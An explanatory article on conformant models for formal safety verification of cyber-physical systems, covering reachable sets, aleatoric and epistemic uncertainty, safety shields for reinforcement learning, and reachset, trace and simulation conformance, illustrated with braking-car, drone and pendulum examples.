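# Conformant Models for Safety Verification: Covering Randomness and Ignorance in Safety-Critical Dynamics

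## What does a safety proof about a physical system prove?

A safety proof for a robot, a vehicle or a learning controller is a mathematical argument that the machine will never enter a dangerous condition, such as a collision. Engineers want such proofs because they can cover infinitely many situations, including those that nobody thought to test. A proof works on equations, so engineers write a model of the machine and its surroundings and prove that the model is safe. The result holds for the machine only if the model is *conformant*, meaning that it allows everything the machine can do that matters for safety. Research on how to define, build and check conformant models draws on control theory and on formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves programs and machines correct.

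Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, uses a bouncing ball to show that a safety proof is about a model. The model is in a file called bouncing-ball.kyx, written for KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that mix software with physical motion. Renaming the file car.kyx and rerunning the proof would not make any car safer. The model doesn't describe real balls accurately either. The proof fixes the damping coefficient, the share of its speed that the ball keeps at each bounce, at exactly 1, so the modelled ball returns to its starting height for ever. The theorem that the ball stays between the floor and its starting height is true of real balls, but the proof gives no reason to believe that, because it doesn't cover the behaviour of any real ball. Platzer distinguishes building the model right, so that its controllers work inside it, from building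 the right model, one that suitably covers all real behaviour. A theorem prover helps with the first, but the second needs evidence about the world.

The *target system* is the real machine whose safety is in question, or a detailed simulator used in its place. A *nominal model* predicts one behaviour for each starting state and input. A *safety model* is the model used in the proof, usually a simpler one with uncertainty added.

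### States, inputs and reachable sets

The *state* of a system is the list of numbers that, together with what happens next, settles its future: for a car on a straight road, position and speed. An *input* is what the controller applies, such as brake pressure. The *dynamics* are the rule that turns the present state and input into the next state. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, write all this in discrete time steps. Leaving fixed parameters aside, their model is

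$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k), \qquad y_k = g(x_k, u_k, w_k), \qquad w_k \in \mathcal{W}.$$

Here $x_k$ is the state at step $k$, $u_k$ is the input, and $y_k$ is the output, meaning the quantities one measures or cares about. The disturbance $w_k$ can take any value in a bounded set $\mathcal{W}$, called the *uncertainty set*. If $\mathcal{W}$ holds a single value, this is a nominal model. If it holds more, one starting state and one input sequence can lead to many outputs, and the set of all possible outputs at step $k$ is the *reachable set* $\mathcal{Y}_k$.

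The designer also marks an *unsafe set* $\mathcal{U}_k$, for instance the stretch of road that another car may occupy at that moment. The system is safe over the chosen horizon if

$$\mathcal{Y}_k \cap \mathcal{U}_k = \emptyset \quad \text{for every step } k.$$

Exact reachable sets can be computed only in special cases. *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control* (2025) describes the usual alternative, which starts with a simple shape that contains all possible initial states. Each step pushes the current shape through the dynamics and encloses the result in another simple shape. Each shape is an *over-approximation*, meaning that it contains every true behaviour and possibly others. If none of the shapes touches the unsafe set, the model is safe. The excess tends to grow because each step starts from the enlarged shape left by the previous one, which is known as the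 wrapping effect.

### A car on a wet road

Take a car at 20 m/s, or 72 km/h, with a stationary obstacle ahead. A nominal model gives it a constant deceleration of 8 m/s² and brakes that act at once. Its stopping distance is $v^2/2b = 400/16 = 25$ m, so a gap of 30 m is enough, and the proof takes one line. Now let it rain. The car manages 5 m/s², and 0.15 s pass before the brakes bite. The distance becomes

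$$\frac{v^2}{2b} + \varepsilon v = \frac{400}{10} + 0.15 \cdot 20 = 43 \text{ m}.$$

With the 30 m gap that the first proof certified, the car hits the obstacle at about 11 m/s.

There is no mistake in the algebra. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, gave a machine-checked proof of a more general condition, under which a robot that can accelerate at up to $A$ keeps clear of stationary obstacles if its distance to them exceeds

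$$\frac{v^2}{2b} + \Bigl(1 + \frac{A}{b}\Bigr)\Bigl(v\varepsilon + \tfrac{1}{2} A \varepsilon^2\Bigr).$$

Setting $A = 0$ gives the formula above. Their theorem holds for every positive braking power $b$ and every reaction delay $\varepsilon$, on both dry and wet roads. The error in the example was choosing $b = 8$, which no proof step could have caught. Mitsch and colleagues state that verification finds bugs in the model or shows that it has none, but cannot show whether the model is realistic.

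A safety model of the same car allows any deceleration between 5 and 8 m/s² and any delay between 0 and 0.15 s. After one second the car may be 16 to 18.2 m down the road, and after two seconds 24 to 31.4 m. The reachable set now includes the obstacle at 30 m, so the check fails and the gap gets no certificate, whereas a 45 m gap would pass.

Adding uncertainty to a model helps only as far as the bounds are true. A distance of 45 m is safe on a real wet road only if the car can always brake at 5 m/s² or more. The Highway Code's *Driving in adverse weather conditions (226 to 237)*, part of Britain's official guidance for road users, puts stopping distances in the wet at no less than double the dry ones. For this car that means at least 50 m, so the certificate for 45 m would be wrong too.

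The safety check also needs the phrase "for every step", because a check of the final state alone can miss an earlier collision. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a rule set for self-driving cars from *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), defines a safe following distance from the follower's response time, the least braking it will apply and the hardest braking the leader might apply. The formula compares where the two cars come to rest. Koopman, Osyk and Weast point out in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) that a follower with better brakes can pass this comparison and still hit the leader before the cars stop. Suppose the leader drives at 20 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s², while the follower drives at 30 m/s, brakes at 9 m/s² and reacts instantly. Both need 50 m to stop, so the formula requires no gap. But after two seconds of braking the follower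 has gained 10 m on the leader, so the cars collide if the initial gap was smaller than that. The paper adds a second condition to the distance equation to rule out these earlier collisions.

### Why over-approximation errs on one side

Lützow and colleagues use one of several formal definitions of conformance, in which the safety model's reachable set contains the target system's at every step, for every admissible starting state and input sequence. Suppose the model is conformant in this sense. If the target system could reach an unsafe output at step $k$, that output would also lie in the model's reachable set, and the check would fail. So if the check passes, the target system cannot reach an unsafe output, and this conclusion relies only on containment.

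A failed check is harder to interpret. The system may be dangerous, the model may allow behaviour that the system cannot show, or the computation may be too loose. The safety model above gives an example of the second case, since it rules out a 35 m gap on a dry road, where the car would have stopped in 25 m. *Adaptive Parameter Tuning for Reachability Analysis of Linear Systems* (2020) deals with the third case, in which poor settings of the algorithm, such as the time step, inflate the computed sets until they touch an unsafe region that the exact reachable set avoids. These settings have nothing to do with the physical system, so better ones can remove the false alarm at no risk. *Safe & Robust Reachability Analysis of Hybrid Systems* (2017) counts false alarms as acceptable in safety analysis (and calls them "false negatives", where many readers would expect "false positives"). That seems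 right for judging safety, but a false alarm can still keep a machine from doing its work.

A nominal model can make a system look safer or more dangerous than it is, and there is no warning when it makes the system look safer. According to Lützow and colleagues, a model that predicts a single trajectory can hide an unsafe behaviour until late testing of the assembled product, when a repair means revisiting the requirements, architecture and control logic.

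### Checking the actions of a learning controller

Reinforcement learning trains a controller, called the *agent*, by trial and error. In each state, the agent picks an action, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy (its rule for picking actions) to collect more reward. While learning, it tries many bad actions, which is harmless in a video game but unacceptable when the agent controls a robot arm next to a person.

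Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out a common framework for methods that guarantee safety both during training and afterwards. Its centre is the *safety function* $\varphi(s, a)$, which returns 1 if the verification procedure has shown action $a$ in state $s$ to be safe, and 0 otherwise. The actions that get a 1 are the *provably safe actions* $\mathbb{A}_\varphi(s)$. Writing $\mathbb{A}_s(s)$ for the actions that truly are safe and $\mathbb{A}$ for all actions,

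$$\mathbb{A}_\varphi(s) \subseteq \mathbb{A}_s(s) \subseteq \mathbb{A}.$$

The safety function may reject a safe action. It must never accept an unsafe one.

The verifier accepts an action only if every state $s'$ that the safety model can reach by taking it is safe and has at least one provably safe action of its own. Safety over the whole run then follows by induction. The system starts in a state with a provably safe action and takes it. The next state is safe and has another provably safe action, so the step can repeat until the episode ends. (The last state only has to be safe, since nothing follows it.) The induction assumes that the state that actually comes next is always one the safety model could reach. Once the real system enters a state outside that reachable set, the guarantee no longer holds.

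Two methods avoid checking the entire future at every step, which the definition seems to require. Engineers can compute a *control invariant set* in advance, a region in which some available action always keeps the system inside despite disturbances, and then check only that the next step lands there. Alternatively, the verifier can predict the reachable sets for the proposed action followed by a fallback plan that ends in a permanently safe state, which for the car is standstill. Suppose the car's controller decides every 0.1 s and uses the wet-road figures. At 20 m/s with 50 m of free road, holding speed for one more cycle uses 2 m and leaves 48 m. Full braking needs 43 m, so the action passes. With 44 m of free road, the same action would leave only 42 m, so it fails, but the car can still stop in time if it brakes immediately.

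Krasowski and colleagues sort the existing methods by what happens to an action that fails:

- **Action replacement** executes something else, either a random draw from the provably safe actions or the output of a failsafe controller, such as full braking.
- **Action projection** executes the provably safe action closest to the proposed one, $\arg\min_{\hat a} \operatorname{dist}(a, \hat a)$ subject to $\varphi(s, \hat a) = 1$.
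- **Action masking** restricts the choice beforehand, so that the agent can only pick from $\mathbb{A}_\varphi(s)$.

Replacement needs only one safe action at a time. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it as often the easiest method to implement, and it did best in Krasowski and colleagues' own benchmark. Projection stays closer to the action the agent intended, but the corrected action sits on the edge of the provably safe set, where a small numerical error can make it unsafe, and the next state often leaves few safe actions to choose from. Masking has to find a large part of the safe set in every state, which is simple for a short list of actions and hard for continuous ones such as joint speeds. *X-Safe* (2026), a safeguard for robot arms, nevertheless uses continuous masking because projection to the boundary frequently made learning and deployment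 unstable.

The choice among them matters little for safety because they all call the same function $\varphi$. That function is exactly as trustworthy as the model behind it.

### Three demands on the safety model

Krasowski and colleagues therefore require a conformant model. It must over-approximate both *aleatoric* uncertainty, the variation between repetitions that more knowledge would not remove at the chosen level of description, and *epistemic* uncertainty, the ignorance that more knowledge could reduce. It must also cover all safety-relevant aspects of the system and its environment. Where no such model exists, they say, provably safe reinforcement learning is "not applicable", and only methods with weaker guarantees or none remain.

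In the braking example, aleatoric uncertainty is the scatter among repeated stops on the same wet road. Epistemic uncertainty includes not knowing whether the road is wet. A wide enough range for deceleration and delay covers both. Covering all safety-relevant aspects is a separate requirement, which determines what quantities the model must contain. The example has only one dimension and a stationary obstacle, so widening the brake uncertainty cannot account for a sideways skid or a pedestrian who steps off the kerb.

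An omission of this kind can make a bad controller appear safe. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) describes a model of an automated vehicle with assumptions so strict that the vehicle can only brake. A faulty controller can be proved safe in this model because the situations in which it would be at fault never arise. Assumptions that are too loose can instead make it impossible to prove any controller safe, as when obstacles may appear directly in front of a moving car.

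None of the three demands requires the model to be realistic in detail. The transfer argument uses only containment, so the model can omit tyre temperature, brake hydraulics and suspension, provided the real deceleration never falls below the assumed minimum and the real delay never exceeds the assumed maximum. A detailed simulator that predicts the average stopping distance to within a centimetre would be less useful for the proof, because many real stops are longer than the average.

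Mitsch and colleagues use similarly simple models. They treat the robot as a point and let obstacles move in any continuous way up to a known top speed, without assuming where an obstacle is heading. They underestimate what the robot can do and overestimate what the obstacles can do. They also leave some of the robot's own behaviour open, for example by letting a position sensor return any value within an error range, so fitting a better sensor later need not require a new proof. Simple models make verification efficient, which matters when a check has to run between two decisions of a moving machine. However, the uncertainty set has to be widened to cover each omitted detail that affects safety, and if it becomes too wide, the agent is left with only trivial safe actions, such as Krasowski and colleagues' example of standing still at the side of the road forever.

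## Which uncertainties must the model cover?

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty with a coin toss and the question of whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". Someone who speaks no Swahili may be as unsure about the word as about the coin. A dictionary can remove the epistemic uncertainty about the word, but reading can't remove the aleatoric uncertainty about the toss.

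### Where the line falls

Engineers usually follow the definitions in *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009). Uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if the modeller sees none. The same uncertainty can therefore change from one kind to the other when the model changes.

A model that tracks only a car's position and speed has to treat the scatter in stopping distance as random. Lützow and colleagues list temperature, surface contamination and the brake's earlier use among the causes of varying friction. A model that also tracks disc temperature can predict part of the scatter, but it introduces uncertainty about how friction depends on temperature. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the general point that extra variables tend to lower aleatoric uncertainty and raise epistemic uncertainty, because the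 richer model needs more data to fit.

Some recent critics doubt that two categories are enough. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for many different concepts. *Position* (2025) gives the example of model bias, the error that remains in even the best model of a chosen type. Some definitions count it as aleatoric and others as epistemic.

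*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that some epistemic uncertainty doesn't shrink with more data of the same kind. In its construction, a hidden coin decides the outcome in one region, but all the measurements come from another region, where the coin has no effect. Even a million of these measurements reveal nothing about the coin, although a single measurement in the first region would reveal it completely. A car maker would have the same problem if it tested a new tyre only on dry roads to find out how it grips on ice. A few tests on ice would help, but if only one test in 10,000 happens on ice, a thousand tests will probably include none.

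Whether an uncertainty is classed as randomness or ignorance makes no difference to containment. A car without enough braking power hits the obstacle whether the shortfall was random or a fact that nobody had checked. The distinction does help the engineer judge whether measurement could shrink the uncertainty set. After Young's result, the engineer must also ask which measurements to make.

A learning system's estimate of its own epistemic uncertainty is also unreliable. A common method is to train several neural networks separately and measure how much they disagree. Young proves that under one form of training the disagreement falls to zero while the true uncertainty stays positive. Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, used such ensembles to estimate uncertainty about rewards, and knew of no clear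 evidence that the estimates stabilize as data accumulate. Agreement among networks is therefore a poor reason to narrow a safety bound.

### Where each uncertainty enters the equations

The model in the previous section put every uncertainty into one disturbance $w_k$. Separating them gives

$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, q) + w_k, \qquad y_k = g(x_k) + v_k, \qquad x_0 = \hat{x}_0 + e_0.$$

The parameter $q$ is unknown but constant throughout the run. The disturbance $w_k$ and the sensor noise $v_k$ can change at every step, and $e_0$ is the error in the estimated starting state $\hat{x}_0$. Each of these four uncertainties lies in its own bounded set.

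| Source | Where it enters | Example in a car |
|---|---|---|
| Outside disturbance | $w_k$ | Gusts and bumps |
| Sensor noise | $v_k$ | Jitter in the speed reading |
| Unknown constant | $q$ | Weight of the load |
| Unknown starting state | $e_0$ | Error in the initial distance to an obstacle |
| Wrong equations | $w_k$, or extra terms inside $f$ | Air drag left out |
| Linearisation error | $w_k$ | A curved drag law replaced by a straight line |

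Errors from wrong equations are hard to bound because they depend on the state. Air drag decelerates a typical 1,500 kg car by about 0.1 m/s² at 20 m/s and about 0.4 m/s² at 40 m/s. If a model omits drag and its builders test it only at town speeds, an error bound of 0.1 m/s² will look right but be too small at motorway speeds.

Linearisation error arises when engineers replace a curved function with a straight line to make the reachable sets easier to compute. They can calculate the error here because they know the full equation. Drag on this car is about $0.00026\,v^2$. The tangent line at 20 m/s is off by $0.00026\,(v-20)^2$, which is 0.026 m/s² at 30 m/s. Adding that amount to the bound on $w_k$ covers the error for every speed between 10 and 30 m/s.

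A model may let an unknown constant $q$ vary at every step, because a constant sequence is one of the sequences it then allows. The reachable set may grow, but it still contains the true behavior. The reverse, treating a varying quantity as constant, is unsafe. Lützow and colleagues ran eight brake tests with the same disc and pad under different temperatures and surface conditions, and fitted a separate model to each. The coefficient linking brake pressure to the commanded pressure ranged from 2.2 to 4.1. Their model therefore adds a bounded uncertainty that can change at every step to this coefficient and to the other fitted ones.

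### How errors add up over time

Suppose a vehicle's acceleration can differ from the model's by up to 0.1 m/s², and an engineer wants to know how far its position can be off after 10 s. In the worst case the error stays at its limit throughout, and the displacement is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 0.1 \cdot 10^2 = 5 \text{ m}.$$

Now suppose that the error takes a fresh, independent value every 0.1 s, uniformly distributed between −0.1 and 0.1 m/s². Positive and negative errors partly cancel. With error limit $\bar a$, duration $T$ and step length $\Delta t$, adding the variances of all the steps gives a standard deviation of about

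$$\sigma \approx \frac{\bar{a}}{3}\sqrt{T^3\,\Delta t} = \frac{0.1}{3}\sqrt{1000 \cdot 0.1} \approx 0.33 \text{ m}.$$

The worst case, a displacement of 5 m, is fifteen times this figure and would require the error to be at its limit a hundred times in a row. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent bounded quantities, limits the chance of being off by more than 3 m after 10 s to less than three in a million.

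The calculation fails if the error is a constant bias. A road that slopes by 1% changes the acceleration by about 0.1 m/s² for as long as the slope lasts, and a badly calibrated accelerometer can add a similar constant error to its readings. These errors don't cancel over time, so the vehicle ends up 5 m from its predicted position. Even if the bias varies from trip to trip, with the same uniform distribution as before, the standard deviation of the position error is 2.9 m. A histogram of one reading from each of a thousand trips would look the same in both cases, because single readings show how large the errors are but not whether they persist.

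Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen warn that epistemic uncertainty can make random events depend on one another, and that an analyst who misjudges the kind of uncertainty may overlook the dependence. For example, an unknown slope affects all hundred time steps at once.

The smaller figure is justified when the engineer has evidence that the errors average zero and are independent from step to step, and when a small probability of exceeding the margin is acceptable. The engineer also needs evidence of how often the error changes. If it changes once a second instead of ten times a second, the standard deviation rises from 0.33 m to about 1.05 m with the same ±0.1 m/s² bound.

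Often only part of the error is a constant bias. If calibration limits the bias to ±0.02 m/s² and the remaining ±0.08 m/s² is independent, the bias can contribute up to 1 m. The probability that the independent part contributes more than 2.4 m is below three in a million. The margin is then 3.4 m, compared with 5 m when the whole error is treated as worst-case.

### Sets and probabilities

A set specifies which values are possible, and a probability distribution also gives how often each occurs. A safety model that only requires $w_k$ to lie between −0.1 and 0.1 m/s² includes the constant bias, because it doesn't restrict how one step relates to the next. This is the main advantage of sets for a safety proof. Their main drawback is that a one-in-a-billion sequence counts as much as a common one, so the machine keeps the full 5 m clear even where independence between steps would justify less.

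Sets also represent ignorance more plainly than distributions do. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that a larger set of candidates means less knowledge. A distribution must add up to one, so making one candidate more likely makes another less likely. Their example is a coin of unknown bias. If every bias is equally probable, the predicted chance of heads is one half, the same as for a coin known to be fair. The prediction therefore doesn't show whether the odds are known or completely unknown.

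They also report a Bayesian reply that someone who must decide may not need to know where the uncertainty comes from. This argument applies less to a safety function, which can reject an action, and to an engineer, who can take measurements before deciding.

Distributions with unbounded tails can make the safety check impossible to pass. A Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), for example, allows errors of any size. If Gaussian noise acts on a car's position, the reachable set after one step is the entire road, which overlaps every unsafe set.

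A hard guarantee therefore needs a cut-off. With a cut-off at four standard deviations, about one value in 16,000 falls outside. At ten independent values a second, an hour of driving has roughly a 90% chance of at least one such value. The proof doesn't cover what happens after that, though a crash need not follow. A cut-off at six standard deviations would reduce the rate to about one in 500 million, if the bell curve still describes errors that large, which few data sets could confirm. A physical limit, such as the greatest force a motor can produce, is a better basis for the cut-off than the curve.

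The curve itself comes from data. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, stress that the two kinds of uncertainty often occur together in engineering. Wind on a building is random, for instance, but engineers estimate its long-term statistics from historical records. Li and colleagues note that these estimates are therefore uncertain too, and improve as the records grow. Where no trustworthy bound exists, Krasowski and colleagues point to probabilistic methods.

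### Models that carry both kinds

*Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Badings, Romao and colleagues, 2022) represents one uncertainty with probabilities and another with a set in the same model. Its example is a drone flying in wind, with a mass known only to lie between 0.75 and 1.25 kg. Weather records can supply probabilities for the wind, but nobody knows how likely each mass is, so the model gives the mass only an interval.

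Badings and colleagues turn the drone's continuous motion into an *interval Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process has a list of states and, for each action, the probability of moving to each next state. The interval version replaces each probability with a lower and an upper bound. Badings and colleagues divide the state space into cells and draw many samples of the wind noise. If the drone's mass and starting point were known exactly, each sample would give one landing point, and the share of points in a cell would estimate the probability of landing there. Because the mass and starting point are uncertain, each sample instead gives a box of possible landing points. Boxes entirely inside the cell count towards both bounds, and boxes that only partly overlap it count towards the upper bound alone.

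Suppose 620 of 1,000 boxes lie inside the cell and another 170 overlap its edge. The probability of landing in the cell is then roughly between 0.62 and 0.79, and a correction for the limited number of samples widens the interval a little. More wind samples shrink the correction but not the gap between 0.62 and 0.79, which comes from the size of the boxes. Weighing the drone would make the boxes smaller.

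An algorithm then looks for the policy with the best worst case, assuming that each probability takes the least favourable value in its interval. The result is a controller $c$ and a number $\lambda$, with the guarantee

$$\mathbb{P}\bigl\{V(x_0, \alpha, c) \ge \lambda \ \text{ for every } \alpha \in \Gamma\bigr\} \ge 1 - 2\beta L M.$$

Here $V$ is the probability that the drone, starting from $x_0$, reaches its goal in time without entering an unsafe state, and $\alpha$ is the unknown mass, which can be anywhere in the allowed range $\Gamma$. $L$ is the number of cells, $M$ is the number of actions, and $\beta$ is the chance of error that the designer accepts for each bound. The outer probability is over the wind samples used to build the model. With $\lambda = 0.95$ and a confidence of 99%, at least 95% of flights succeed whatever the mass, unless the samples were misleading, which had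 at most a 1% chance.

The guarantee does not cover a drone of 1.3 kg. It also assumes that the noise is independent from step to step and that its distribution does not change, which a steady wind would violate. Badings and colleagues therefore add an optional disturbance that can take any value in a set and can represent a persistent push of bounded strength.

In a drone simulation with almost no noise, mass was the only real unknown. The simulation compared the interval method, which planned for a range of masses, with a simpler method that assumed a mass of exactly 1 kg. When the true mass was at the edge of its range, 6% of the simpler method's controllers fell short of their guaranteed success probability, while all of the interval method's controllers met theirs. The drone had only two state variables, so the test is stronger evidence of the effect of ignoring uncertainty in mass than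 of how well the interval method would scale.

### Missing variables

Enlarging the bound on a disturbance can sometimes make up for a variable that the model leaves out. Badings and colleagues control the heating of a five-room building, whose ten state variables are too many to divide into cells. They model each room separately and treat heat from the neighbouring rooms as a disturbance. Every room must stay between 18.5 and 23.5 °C, so neighbours can differ by at most 5 °C. This works because the missing temperatures affect a quantity that the model contains, and their effect has a known limit. If one room left its permitted range, the limit would no longer hold for the others.

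A missing variable is harder to cover when its value depends on earlier events. Brakes get hotter over a series of stops and can lose force. A bound taken from single stops with cool brakes may hold for years in town and fail on a long mountain descent. A larger bound would repair the model, but choosing it requires knowing how hot the brakes can get and how that heat affects their force.

For other hazards, like the sideways skid in the braking example, no bound on the disturbance is large enough. Suppose a robot arm carries a heavy part above a workbench, and the model describes only the arm's joint angles and speeds. If the gripper loses pressure, the part falls. Widening the disturbance on the joints makes the arm's predicted position less precise and the check stricter, but joint angles and speeds still can't represent the part falling onto someone's hand.

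*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) separates *ontological* uncertainty, which is doubt about whether a model has the right variables and categories, from the other two kinds. In Hüllermeier and Waegeman's example, repeated tosses can narrow down a coin's bias, but the estimate is of little use if somebody swaps the coin or a new rule makes "invalid toss" a third possible outcome.

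Changing the model's variables fixes this. Krasowski and colleagues note that the state used for safety often includes dimensions that ordinary control would leave out. For the robot arm, the designer could add the gripper's pressure and the position of the part, and mark the space above a person's hands as unsafe. Measurements can then help to bound how fast the pressure can drop, as with any ordinary unknown.

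## When does a model conform to the real system?

A safety proof carries over to a machine if the model contains the machine's behaviour, which can mean the outputs possible at each moment, whole sequences of outputs, or those sequences together with the internal states behind them. A stricter meaning lets more kinds of proof carry over but makes it harder to find a model that qualifies. *Report on Conformance Testing in the Development Process* (Rausch and Oehlerking, 2018) recommends choosing the most permissive conformance relation that still carries over the properties of interest.

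### Test cases and traces

*Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) defines three conformance relations using the same terms. A *test case* $m$ consists of a nominal starting state, which the engineer estimates, and a nominal input sequence, which the controller plans. The true values can differ from these, and disturbances also act on the system, so repeated runs of one test case usually give different outputs. The output sequence of one run is a *trace*. For a system $S$ in test case $m$, $\mathcal{Y}_k^{(m)}(S)$ is the reachable set at step $k$ and $\mathcal{T}_y^{(m)}(S)$ is the set of all possible traces. The target system is $S_T$ and the safety model is $S_M$.

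The input to a conformance test affects which model errors it can reveal. *Report on Conformance Testing of Application Models* (Hartung, Hess et al., 2017) describes two ways to compare an automated car with its model. The full comparison feeds the model the controller's commands. A simplified comparison feeds it the recorded output of the actuators, such as the wheels' actual steering angle, so it can't reveal errors in how the model represents the actuators' response to commands. In the wet-road example, a test that fed the model the measured brake pressure would miss the 0.15 s delay. A safety function has to judge an action before the actuators respond, so its model needs the full comparison.

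### Reachset conformance and the transfer of safety

A model is *reachset-conformant* if

$$\mathcal{Y}_k^{(m)}(S_T) \subseteq \mathcal{Y}_k^{(m)}(S_M) \quad \text{for every step } k \text{ and every test case } m.$$

This is the containment introduced earlier: at each step, the model can show every output that the target system can. With it, the proof that safety carries over takes one line. If the model's reachable set doesn't touch the unsafe set $\mathcal{U}_k$, then

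$$\mathcal{Y}_k^{(m)}(S_T) \cap \mathcal{U}_k \;\subseteq\; \mathcal{Y}_k^{(m)}(S_M) \cap \mathcal{U}_k = \emptyset.$$

*Reachset Conformance Testing of Hybrid Automata* (Roehm, Oehlerking and colleagues, 2016) introduced the definition and proved this transfer. *Reachset Conformance and Automatic Model Adaptation for Hybrid Systems* (Roehm, Rausch and Althoff, 2022) added the converse, that if every safety result about the model also holds for the target system, then the model must be reachset-conformant. The proof takes everything outside the model's reachable set as the unsafe set. The model avoids this set by construction. By assumption, the target system avoids it too, so all its outputs lie inside the model's reachable set.

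Reachset conformance is therefore necessary for an engineer who wants to be free to choose any unsafe set later. A weaker condition can be enough for one kind of unsafe set. The real braking car, for example, decelerates at 5 to 8 m/s² after a delay of up to 0.15 s. A model that uses exactly 5 m/s² and exactly 0.15 s predicts a single position at each moment, so it isn't conformant. But the real car is never further down the road than the modelled one, so a proof that the modelled car stops short of an obstacle ahead also holds for the real car.

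The same model fails for a vehicle coming from behind. It predicts that the car will be at 31.4 m after two seconds, but the real car may have reached only 24 m. A follower whose front is at 27 m by then would hit the real car, even though the model predicts no collision.

### What the sets for single steps leave out

Reachable sets record which outputs can occur at each step, but not which outputs can follow one another. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff illustrate this with a pendulum. Its angle $\theta$ and angular velocity $\omega$ follow

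$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \Delta t\,\omega_k + w_k, \qquad \omega_{k+1} = \omega_k + \Delta t\Bigl(-\frac{g}{l}\sin\theta_k + \tau_k\Bigr),$$

where $\Delta t$ is the step length, $l$ the pendulum's length, $g$ the acceleration due to gravity, $\tau_k$ a scaled motor torque and $w_k$ a disturbance. The output $y_k$ is the measured angle. The pendulum hangs at rest without any torque, and the only uncertainty is a disturbance $w_0$ in the first step, which equals either $a$ or $-a$.

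The first output after the disturbance is $y_1 = w_0$. The velocity at that moment is still zero, because the pendulum was hanging straight down when gravity last acted on it, so the next angle is the same and $y_2 = y_1$. (Gravity starts to pull the angle back at step 3.) Each output can be $a$ or $-a$, which gives

$$\mathcal{Y}_1 = \mathcal{Y}_2 = \{-a, a\}.$$

Taken separately, these two sets allow four sequences, but only $(a, a)$ and $(-a, -a)$ can occur. The sequence $(a, -a)$ would require $w_0$ to equal both $a$ and $-a$.

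The lost property is that the angle keeps its sign between the two steps. Suppose the target system is a faulty mechanism whose angle jumps from $a$ to $-a$ or back. Its reachable sets at steps 1 and 2 are the same as the pendulum's, so the pendulum is a reachset-conformant model of it over these steps. With $a = 0.1$ rad and steps of 0.05 s, the jump averages 4 rad/s, which could break a speed limit. An engineer who relied on the pendulum model's traces would wrongly conclude that the mechanism never makes this jump. The reachable sets alone aren't enough to rule out the jump, even for the pendulum.

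The same problem affects statements about whether a system passes through a place at some time. If a model always alternates between $a$ and $-a$, each of its traces visits $a$ at step 1 or step 2. The real pendulum has the same reachable sets, but half of its possible traces never visit $a$.

Roehm and colleagues gave a more extreme example in 2016. The target system's output is a sine wave between −0.5 and 0.5 that can start at any point of the cycle. The model's output starts anywhere between −1 and 1 and stays constant. The target's reachable set is $[-0.5, 0.5]$ at every moment, which lies inside the model's $[-1, 1]$, so the model is reachset-conformant although the two systems have no trace in common. The model can be used to prove correctly that the target's output never exceeds 1, but it would also lead to the wrong conclusion that an output of 0.4 stays at 0.4.

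The motionless model conforms only because the example has a single test case with an unknown starting point. If a test case could begin at a known output of 0.4, the model would always predict 0.4, but the real output would immediately change. A safety function starts a new prediction from the current state at every decision, so its model has to conform for every state in which the controller may need to decide.

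Engineers can recover a lost connection between steps by including the previous output with the current one. If the pendulum's output is the pair $(y_{k-1}, y_k)$, its reachable set at step 2 is $\{(a,a), (-a,-a)\}$, which excludes the impossible sequence. Including all past outputs turns reachset conformance into trace conformance, but the output then grows with every step.

### Trace and simulation conformance

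A model is *trace-conformant* if

$$\mathcal{T}_y^{(m)}(S_T) \subseteq \mathcal{T}_y^{(m)}(S_M) \quad \text{for every test case } m.$$

Under trace conformance, the model can reproduce each complete output sequence of the target system in a single run. This implies reachset conformance, because any output the target system can produce at step $k$ belongs to some trace, and the model can produce that trace too. The converse fails in general, as the pendulum shows. It holds for a model that predicts only one trace per test case, since both relations then require the target system to follow that prediction exactly.

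Under trace conformance, a temporal property of the outputs that holds for all of the model's traces also holds for the real system. Engineers write such properties in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic, or in metric temporal logic, which adds time limits, as in "whenever the gap falls below 10 m, the speed falls below 5 m/s within 2 s". Showing that the model can do something doesn't prove that the real system can, because the model may have extra behaviours. For example, one of the model's traces may take a robot through a door that the real robot can't go through.

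*Simulation conformance* also covers the internal states. With $z_k = (x_{k+1}, y_k)$, the next state and the present output together, it requires

$$\mathcal{T}_z^{(m)}(S_T) \subseteq \mathcal{T}_z^{(m)}(S_M) \quad \text{for every test case } m.$$

The name comes from *simulation relations* in computer science, in which one system can reproduce every step of another, and doesn't refer to running a simulator. Many simulation relations can link systems with different variables, but the version used here matches each state only with itself, so the model and the target system need the same state variables.

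The model must match the combinations of states and outputs, not just each separately. Suppose the state and the sensor reading always have opposite signs in the target system but the same sign in the model. Both systems produce positive and negative states and positive and negative readings, but never in the same combination.

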